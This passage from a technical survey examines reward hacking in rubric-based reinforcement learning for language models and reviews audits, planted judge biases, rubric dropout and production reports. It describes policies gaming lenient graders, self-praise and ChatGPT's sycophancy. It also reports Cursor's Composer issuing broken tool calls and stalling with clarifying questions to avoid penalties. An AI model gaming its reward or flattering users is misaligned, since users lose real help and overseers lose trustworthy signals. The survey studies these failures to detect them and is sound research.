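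Which errors an audit can detect depends on the independent score it uses. Stronger models that apply the same rubric to the same responses can expose a lenient criterion checker, but not a gap in the rubric. Judges that never see the rubric, or expert criteria held out of training, can expose both. Researchers can also plant a known bias in the judge, which lets them measure that error exactly but reveals no others. Most audits so far have used fixed rubrics, so they measure the problem that co-evolving systems try to solve.

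### A panel of stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B checked the criteria during training. A stronger panel that took no part in training, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

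At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria the checker had begun to credit in the last 25 steps and computed the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward rose steeply while the panel's score flattened. On HealthBench, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

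With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together. The exploitation rate held between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The stronger checker kept hacking from growing during this run but still gave some undeserved credit.

The team sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion, as when an answer gives a bicarbonate dose but not the four-hour period. In 35%, the checker credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

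The stronger checker helped less when the judges compared the trained policy with its starting point without seeing the rubric. On a seven-point scale, overall quality in medicine fell 2.26 points with the weak checker and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, the judges preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts. The medical policy trained with the strong checker wrote more complete answers, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

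Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics contributed to the hacking. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each setup once.

They also devised a cheaper warning signal that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's.

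*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether credit depends on content by having GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70%. Both graders therefore often gave credit for generic statements alone.

### Biases planted on purpose

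A panel of language models may share blind spots with the checker. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the error themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, released in June, the training reward is

clean score + 0.5 × b

Qwen3.5-27B produced the clean score by applying the rubric. A second judge, using the same model, set b to 1 if the response had a planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise of the response itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following and on HealthBench, with one feature per run.

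The gap between the training reward and the clean score is half the share of responses with the feature, so it can't exceed 0.5. The team counted hacking as starting at the first step where both this gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed a threshold. Six of the eight runs hacked. The odds ratio in the table shows how strongly the feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps, where 1 means no association. The scores come from IFBench, an instruction-following test, and HealthBench.

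| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 (31.7 before training) |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 (42.8 before training) |
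| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The policy found a shortcut sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. Self-praise took longest to find on both datasets but did the most damage. The blessing on instruction-following data and the fixed format on HealthBench produced no hacking, possibly because the policy wrote them too rarely to discover the bonus.

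A general benchmark could miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the self-praising policy trained on instruction following scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcut happened to match the judge's preferences. Several of the co-evolving systems rely on this type of benchmark.

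CHERRL doesn't show how much a stronger judge helps, because the same model judged every run. Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly changed how fast a shortcut spread once hacking had begun. The team also built an agent that reads training logs without access to the clean score. Its estimates of when hacking began missed the reference windows by a total of 11 steps over the six runs, while monitors that read one step at a time detected nothing in three of those runs.

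### Whether generated rubrics hold up

Co-evolving systems depend on criteria that a language model writes or rewrites. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 169 questions for which the evidence can't support the requested answer, so an honest response has to admit this. Each question has a certificate that lists the claims an honest answer may and may not make.

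In this test, a model reads the question and the evidence and writes a rubric. Claude Opus 5 then acts as the attacker, reading the rubric and writing an answer designed to score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

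One question requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Eleven rubric generators failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. They failed on 36% to 98% of 45 harder questions, selected because at least two of three earlier generators had failed on them. Rubrics written to match the certificates never failed on those 45, so a sound rubric was possible. Telling generators to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, reducing the best generator's failures on the hard set from 36% to 22%.

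The absolute failure rates are unreliable because they depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same rubrics, answers and scores. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is unclear which of the three was right.

Nobody has tested a co-evolving generator this way. These generators are mostly small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they are trained for the task, and some read the policy's responses before writing rubrics. The threat also differs, because a policy in training usually can't read the rubric but gets thousands of attempts.

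Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, and on 27 of the questions some rubrics failed and others did not. Systems that continually write new rubrics may therefore disrupt an exploit even if the new rubrics are no better on average.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward without adding new criteria. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and scores all responses to a prompt on those that remain. The checker still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

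The audit used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent judge. Every 20 steps, both scored responses to benchmark questions outside the training data. With the full rubric, Sonnet's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The table gives Sonnet's scores for 8-billion-parameter policies.

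| Training reward | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline afterward, and its advantage lasted through runs of two full passes over the data. In science, the decline from the peak to step 600 shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4, so about three quarters of it remained. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

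Random dropping doesn't change the relative incentives on average, so any benefit has to come from the noise. Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 0.6, one on a single criterion and the other on six criteria worth 0.1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 0.3. The first lead is either 0.6 or 0, while the second falls between 0.1 and 0.5 about 97% of the time. Broad improvement therefore earns a steadier reward than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

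Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each independently with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes it half the time. Block dropout raised the independent score further in all six combinations of field and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The team also tested the opposite method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for the unmodified rubric. This is a warning for co-evolving systems, whose rubric generators often earn reward for criteria that separate the responses. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one run of a simplified version of the reweighting method.

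### Making criteria hold together

The other remedy changes how criteria are added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum and scored them on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, and appropriateness is the score on a held-out set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In retraining runs done to see when the damage occurred, most of it came within the first 50 of 300 steps. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

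In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a hard one that the response misses. The team's method, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five parts of a clinical protocol. A response gets the weight for a part only if it meets every criterion in that part and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a part has two easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time each and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time, all independently. Raising the hard one by 10 percentage points adds 8.1 points to the chance of meeting all three, while raising an easy one by 10 adds only 1.8. In a sum with equal weights, either improvement would add the same amount to the expected reward.

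ProRubric reached 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9 on appropriateness, and asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list gave 36.7. Limiting answer length barely helped, at 27.1. Changing the scoring thus recovered over a third of the loss without updating the judge, but every version stayed far below the untrained policy. The problem also depends on the field, since policies trained on writing rubrics with the ordinary sum gained appropriateness.

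### Variation or a better judge

Part of the advantage of co-evolving systems may come from variation in the reward rather than better rubrics. Random dropout is a useful control because it supplies variation alone. A fair test would train the same policy on a fixed rubric, on the same rubric with random dropout, and on a co-evolving rubric, then score all three independently. Nobody appears to have run this test. Yang and colleagues compared dropout only with the full rubric and with reweighting. Fan and Yoon cite dropout in their work on adaptive rubrics but don't include it as a baseline.

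Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric system alternates policy training with revisions to the wording and weights of the rubric's criteria. On HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with MetaRubric. A fresh policy trained on MetaRubric's final rubric, frozen, reached only 9.0. On a dental imaging benchmark, the frozen final rubric also did worse than the ordinary fixed one. The revisions had evidently not produced a rubric that was better in itself. Fan and Yoon conclude that the rubric has to match the policy's errors as they change, but the results would be the same if the benefit came simply from varying the rubric. Each figure comes from a single run.

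Ding and colleagues tested an untrained rubric generator, which is the closest thing to a control. It beat the fixed expert rubrics but not the trained generator, which suggests that both variation and learning contribute. However, its criteria also differed from the experts' in content, which could explain some of its advantage over them.

*RARE* (2026) tests a single rubric update more cleanly by splitting training at a checkpoint into two branches with the same optimizer state, random state and data order. One branch kept the original rubric, the other switched to a revised one, and both rubrics stayed fixed for 20 steps. The revised rubric gave better results at all three checkpoints tested. Continued rubric changes can't explain this, but novelty could, because the policy had already had time to adapt to the old rubric. Twenty steps is also too short to show whether the policy would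 learn to game the new rubric, since the earliest hacking in CHERRL began at step 68.

Dropout's effect on the decline also complicates the benchmark comparisons. If a fixed-rubric policy has passed its peak by the end of a run, a co-evolving system can beat it just by declining more slowly. Comparing each system's best checkpoint as well as its last would show whether the co-evolving system reached a higher peak or only declined more slowly.

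### Auditing a co-evolving system

HarnessRL, with its separate reference ranking, has come closest to a full audit. MetaRubric evaluated its policies with an outside judge and expert labels, but only after training, and the curves that show a panel's scores falling come from fixed-rubric runs. DynamicRubric, CoCA and RACE mostly tested finished policies, and none of them compared the criterion checker's credits with a stronger panel's judgments throughout training. Ding and colleagues warn that their evaluator may drift toward narrow criteria and that the policy may learn to exploit the evaluator's quirks.

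Because the rubric's criteria keep changing, an independent audit of hacking would need a fixed standard. Auditors could score every checkpoint on the same held-out expert criteria, and separately ask a panel whether the checker gave credit correctly under the current rubric. This panel must not have influenced the rubric's revisions. MetaRubric, for example, accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel, so that panel could not serve as the auditor.

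Runs should use several random seeds and continue well past the point where a fixed rubric peaks, which was around step 200 to 240 in the two medical audits. Checkpoints need to be frequent because dynamic rubrics adapt only to behavior the policy has already produced, as *RubricArmor* points out, and an exploit can spread between updates.

The auditors could also plant a bias in the criterion checker, as in CHERRL, and let the rubric evolve while the checker stays frozen. This would show whether rewriting the criteria protects a policy from a checker that always favors self-praise.

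## What production systems report

Most audits and benchmark experiments train a policy of 4 to 32 billion parameters for a few hundred steps. Companies with public language models train much larger ones, retrain them for months or years, and can see how millions of people respond. Their records can therefore reveal exploits that no researcher planted or searched for.

It is hard to tell from the same records why something happened. A deployed assistant has no gold reward. Many companies run A/B tests, which compare the new and old models fairly by giving the new one to a random share of users and the old one to the rest. But the two models usually also differ in their data, settings and several parts of their reward, so a better result can't show what updating the judge contributed.

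Companies also choose what to publish. If a company describes an exploit in its own product, the exploit almost certainly happened, but a report that mentions none is weak evidence that none occurred. Shan and Shao note that laboratories often only partly document their use of rubrics in production.

### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated its reward model about once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. They were paid testers rather than customers, but Anthropic deployed each new policy to them as a company would deploy a product. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the final reward model, which was trained on all three sets of comparisons.

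| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16) from the starting policy, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The reward model was least accurate on responses from the newest policies, where accurate ranking mattered most. Bai and colleagues explain that two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

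Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly loop to those trained without it. But those policies also had about 20% more labels and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. It trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only responses from the starting policy and the other using an even mixture of the three sets. With everything else equal, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture's reward model. Wolf and colleagues later found the same in simulation.

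One remaining difference was the pool of crowdworkers, which changed during the project. Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so the newer labels may have been better partly because better workers supplied them.

The loop supplied the comparisons among high-scoring responses that the team wanted. The reward model's scores were still unreliable, since crowdworkers' preferences between policies did not match its predictions. The loop also could not correct the early policies' tendency to recommend therapy, because the weekly rounds collected no harmlessness comparisons. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

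Weekly retraining also doesn't correct errors in the labels. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although the instructions told them that lying isn't helpful. A reward model retrained on such labels will keep rewarding invented links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, almost nine times Anthropic's total, in 14 weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). It gathered new labels before each round of training because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it isn't trained on the latest policy's responses. Meta also kept older public comparisons in the training data, partly in the hope of preventing reward hacking.

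As the policies improved, annotators more often rated the two responses as nearly equal, which made their labels less informative. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they called the difference negligible, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, and the third had more trouble than its predecessors writing poems that rhyme. For each prompt, the previous version wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best, and the new version trained to imitate it. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, though it gives no figures. The failure looks more like forgetting than reward hacking. A policy that learns only from its immediate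 predecessor can lose a skill that the predecessor seldom showed, even if the reward model is kept up to date.

The team also checked for overoptimization by scoring its policies with a second reward model, trained on public preference data. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the team suggests that the repeated updates may be the reason. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public data and could share errors with the second model, such as a preference for long answers.

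Meta's reward models preferred the final policy to ChatGPT more often than GPT-4 or human raters did. GPT-4 still preferred it more than 60% of the time. Human raters, who could also call a tie, preferred it on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT on about 32%. The human test used different prompts, so these figures don't measure the reward models' error precisely, but they are what one would expect if training had raised the policy's reward-model scores a little more than it raised human preference for its responses.

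### When the policy is also the judge

More recent systems drop the separate reward model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and judges its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the training works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
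2. During reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to an open-ended prompt. Acting as a critic, it then ranks them by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics.
3. The critic keeps training on the policy's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Kimi says in its announcement of the model that the third step is meant to keep the critic accurate on the latest policy. In effect, this is co-evolution with checkable tasks as the anchor. Hong and colleagues used a program to train their judge in a similar way, but their judge scored mathematics too, whereas Kimi's critic has to apply what it learns from mathematics to creative writing. Checkable tasks can plausibly teach a critic to notice a wrong step in an argument, but they can't teach it to tell whether an essay is dull or a piece of advice sounds too certain. The Kimi team reports broad improvements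 in open-ended work but does not isolate the effect of this step.

To eliminate reward hacking, the rubrics also forbid a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good response. The second rule suggests that self-praise was a realistic choice among the biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted in their judge. For instruction following, the team added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have met the instructions. It also penalized responses that exceeded a length limit set for each type of task.

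The two rules may also make the model overstate its certainty on questions that have no clear answer. The Kimi team warns that the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", which are a kind of self-assessment, and that another rubric rewards a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The team presents this overconfidence as a possible side effect and doesn't measure it. If it occurs, a rule meant to stop reward hacking would have led the model to switch from praising its answer to sounding sure of it.

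User votes would probably not reveal the change. Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. Voters evidently liked its answers, but they may have liked the answers' confident tone too.

DeepSeek reports a similar design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it has dropped reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy itself evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human labels. It reports no comparison with a frozen judge and no measure of reward hacking to support these claims.

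This arrangement is appealing because every improvement in the policy's reasoning is also available to the judge, so the judge can't fall behind. But the judge also has the policy's blind spots. If the model has learned a false medical claim as true, it will both write the claim and approve it. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is another reason for caution, because retraining did not make a verifier of the prover's own size harder to fool. In Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, the policy and the judge are the same model, so outside information matters even more. Kimi K2 gets it from checkable tasks, and DeepSeek-V4 gets it from human labels.

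A production system can also use rubrics without updating its judge. For GLM-5, for example, Shan and Shao report a list of criteria for conversation and role-play, such as creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

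OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. An April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

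A simple calculation shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Let the primary signal score a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, and let the thumbs signal score it 1 above. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, flattery changes the reward by

w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.35. At 40%, it raises the reward by 0.1. Training starts to encourage flattery once the weight passes one third. OpenAI has not published its weights, and these numbers are only an illustration. They show how a signal that looks useful when tested alone can remove a safeguard when added to others.

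The thumbs data came from the product's own users reacting to its answers, so coverage error should have been small. But the data contained shared error, since people sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. More data of this kind would only have measured that preference more accurately. The update added a new signal rather than just refreshing an existing judge, but refreshing a judge with user ratings brings in the same bias.

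OpenAI's offline tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Its A/B test also looked good, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and usage patterns. These measured much the same user approval that the new reward signal had already trained the model to get, so the test wasn't an independent check. The useful warning came from a few expert testers, who felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

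The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

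OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and notes that the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Without a published test that removes one change at a time, nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

### Training on what programmers do

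Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and trains directly on its users' behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it does this for Composer, its coding model. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version for regressions. If the tests go well, it releases that version. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day.

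This speed keeps the training data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on data from an older version would make the model more likely to push some behavior past the point where it still helps.

Cursor's engineers wrote rules that compute the reward from user behavior, so the system has no trained reward model that could become outdated. The rules can still be bad, and training exposed two bad ones.

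The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. For example, if a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, the attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0.

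Discarded examples produce no updates, so training can't have rewarded the broken calls directly. It more likely lowered the probability of valid calls that ended in failure, and some of that probability moved to the broken calls, which no update penalized. The collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in online training may have had a similar cause. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

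The second exploit was harder to correct. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't just penalize questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward didn't limit how often Composer asked, and Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not stepped in. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behavior. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula or say how long either exploit lasted.

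An A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5 found that edits stayed in users' code more often (by 2.28%), that users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (by 3.13%), and that responses arrived faster (by 10.3%). These gains are modest, but they were measured in real work, and few of the experiments with language-model referees have comparable evidence. However, the first two measures are close to what the training rewards, and they can also improve for the wrong reason. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits will survive, so the second exploit could have raised the edit-persistence figure. The share of responses with edits revealed the exploit, but it does not measure quality on its own.

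Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater danger in live training but also harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done will notice a model that cheats. They therefore see each exploit as a bug report, which fits the two they found, since both left users without the code they had asked for. The argument fails for exploits that users enjoy, as they at first enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery, and for faults that users discover late. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit may go unnoticed for months. Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks. Users will then react less often but to a finished result, which could expose more of these faults.

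### A co-evolved model in WeChat Search

DynamicRubric, which alternates between training a rubric generator and a policy, is the only co-evolving rubric system with a reported deployment. Its team used the method on an 80-billion-parameter model that writes AI answers in WeChat Search, ten times the size of the policies in its benchmark experiments. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports that the new model beat the previous production model in an A/B test, with statistically significant increases in total searches, time spent by users and the number of positive user actions. The new model then fully replaced the old one and now handles tens of millions of requests a day.

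The team withholds the exact figures for business confidentiality reasons. With that much traffic, even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show how large the gain was. The measures are also ambiguous. Users may search more because they trust the answers or because the first answer didn't help. They may spend longer on a page because it is useful or because it is long. The third measure is a total instead of a rate, so it could rise just because people searched more.

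The test shows that a policy trained this way can satisfy a very large number of users well enough for a company to keep it. It doesn't show that co-evolution was responsible, because it compared the new model with the old production model, not with the same model trained on fixed rubrics. The team reports no check for reward hacking in production.

In the published experiments, the anchor was a fixed public set of ranked answers. In production, the team refreshes it so that the rubric generator can adapt to changing goals. Newer anchor answers may also be more similar to the policy's current ones, which the method relies on. But people or a stronger model must rank the new answers, and biased rankings would skew the generator just as biased thumbs ratings skewed ChatGPT. In its account of the deployment, the team doesn't say who supplies the rankings or how often it replaces them.

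## What updating the judge costs in labels and compute

The rubric generator behind WeChat's search answers needs newly ranked answers to keep it from drifting, and someone has to supply those rankings. Updating a judge requires collecting fresh labels, retraining the judge on them, scoring the policy's responses during training, and checking that the new judge is better than the old one. Most papers measure the labels or compute used in only one or two of these steps. A method that needs no new labels may need several times as much scoring, or may depend on a dataset that someone else paid for.

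### Fresh labels

The number of labels a team needs depends heavily on which responses it labels. In the Google DeepMind experiment, training with fewer than 20,000 well-chosen labels collected along the way worked as well as training with 200,000 collected beforehand.

Labels from a language model are cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o decide which rubric criteria 500 answers to science questions met. The 3,766 verdicts cost about $2.43, or 65 cents per thousand. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 63 hours.

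A judge trained on such labels inherits GPT-4o's errors. When members of the research team checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on a different set of prompts, they agreed with 90.9% by weight. They disagreed mostly about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, which matter most in open-ended work.

Anchors can cost far more than the labels for one update. DynamicRubric trains its generator on 24,000 prompts, each with seven ranked answers. Each ranking gives 21 pairs, so this anchor contains about 500,000 comparisons. EvoRubrics relies on expert rubrics for 4,000 medical questions, which would take 2,000 hours to write at half an hour each. Both teams used public datasets, so neither paper's cost figures include the anchor. A team working on legal advice or company reports might find no suitable public dataset and have to pay for its own.

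### Retraining on old and new labels

Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 new labels in each of four rounds. A judge that trains on all the labels so far processes 1,000 examples in the first round, 2,000 in the second, 3,000 in the third and 4,000 in the fourth. That makes 10,000 examples for each epoch, or pass through the data, compared with 4,000 if it trains only on the newest labels. For R rounds of n labels, the two totals are

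n R(R + 1)/2 and n R

so pooling costs (R + 1)/2 times as much. The ratio is 2.5 after four rounds and 7.5 after fourteen, the number of weekly batches that Meta collected for Llama 2. If Meta's batches had been equal in size and it had retrained on everything after each one, its reward model would have processed about 10.6 million comparisons per epoch instead of 1.4 million.

Training the judge on an equal sample from each round, capped at 1,000 labels per update, keeps the total number of labels processed at 4,000, but it worked less well than pooling. Continuing to train the old judge on new labels, with 10% of older data mixed in, would require processing about 4,300.

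Retraining the judge usually takes a modest amount of compute if the judge is small and the team updates it only a few times. Methods that update the judge at every step need a substantial amount. EvoRubrics keeps the compute low by training only its two small adapters, and switching between them takes under two seconds.

### Scoring responses during training

For rubric systems, scoring is often the largest compute cost. The number of criterion checks for each prompt is

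answers × rubric sets × criteria per set

Grading 8 answers to a prompt against 4 rubric sets of 10 criteria each takes 320 checks, compared with 80 for one fixed rubric of 10 criteria. If each check cost as much as a GPT-4o verdict did in the study by Xie and colleagues, one pass over 10,000 prompts would cost about $2,100 with four rubric sets and about $520 with the fixed rubric.

EvoRubrics scores 4 answers to each question against 4 rubric sets of 9 to 11 criteria each, which takes 144 to 176 checks. A single rubric of ten criteria would take about 40. Ding and colleagues instead count judge calls, where one call scores one answer under one rubric. They timed 500 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the outside judge.

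| Method | Questions per step | Judge calls per step | Hours for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert rubrics | 8 | 32 | 33.9 |
| Criteria added during training by an outside model | 8 | 40 | 42.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 4 | About 80 | 60.5 |

The team reports that EvoRubrics adds 78% to the time per step and calls this overhead moderate. But each step handles half as many questions, so EvoRubrics takes about 3.6 times as long per question as the fixed rubrics. At the measured pace, one pass over the 4,000 training questions would take about 121 hours, compared with 34 hours with fixed rubrics.

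The running time also understates the cost of the outside judge. Ding and colleagues send many calls at once, so the time grows more slowly than the number of calls, but each call still costs money. EvoRubrics makes about five times as many calls per question as the fixed rubrics, and this count seems incomplete because it does not list the scoring of the 16 revised answers per question that the generator's constructiveness reward requires.

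DynamicRubric writes one rubric for each group of eight responses, so scoring the policy takes no more checks than it would with a fixed rubric of the same length. The extra compute goes to writing a new rubric for every group, which requires the generator to read all eight responses. An appendix to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* compares the cost of training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different judges, expressed as multiples of the cost of training with a simple rule as the reward.

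| Judge | GPUs the team must reserve | GPU hours used |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, no model | 1 | 1 |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 1.125 | 2.2 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model that sees all eight responses | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 1 | 2.5, not counting the writing of the rubrics |
| DynamicRubric | 1 | 3.0 |

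The paper says that DynamicRubric needs less compute than larger judges. It does let a team reserve fewer GPUs, because the policy, generator and criterion checker are the same size and can take turns on the same hardware. But only one of the larger judges, the 70-billion-parameter model that is given all the responses, uses more GPU hours than DynamicRubric. Taking turns also makes each step slower, because the checker can't start until the generator finishes.

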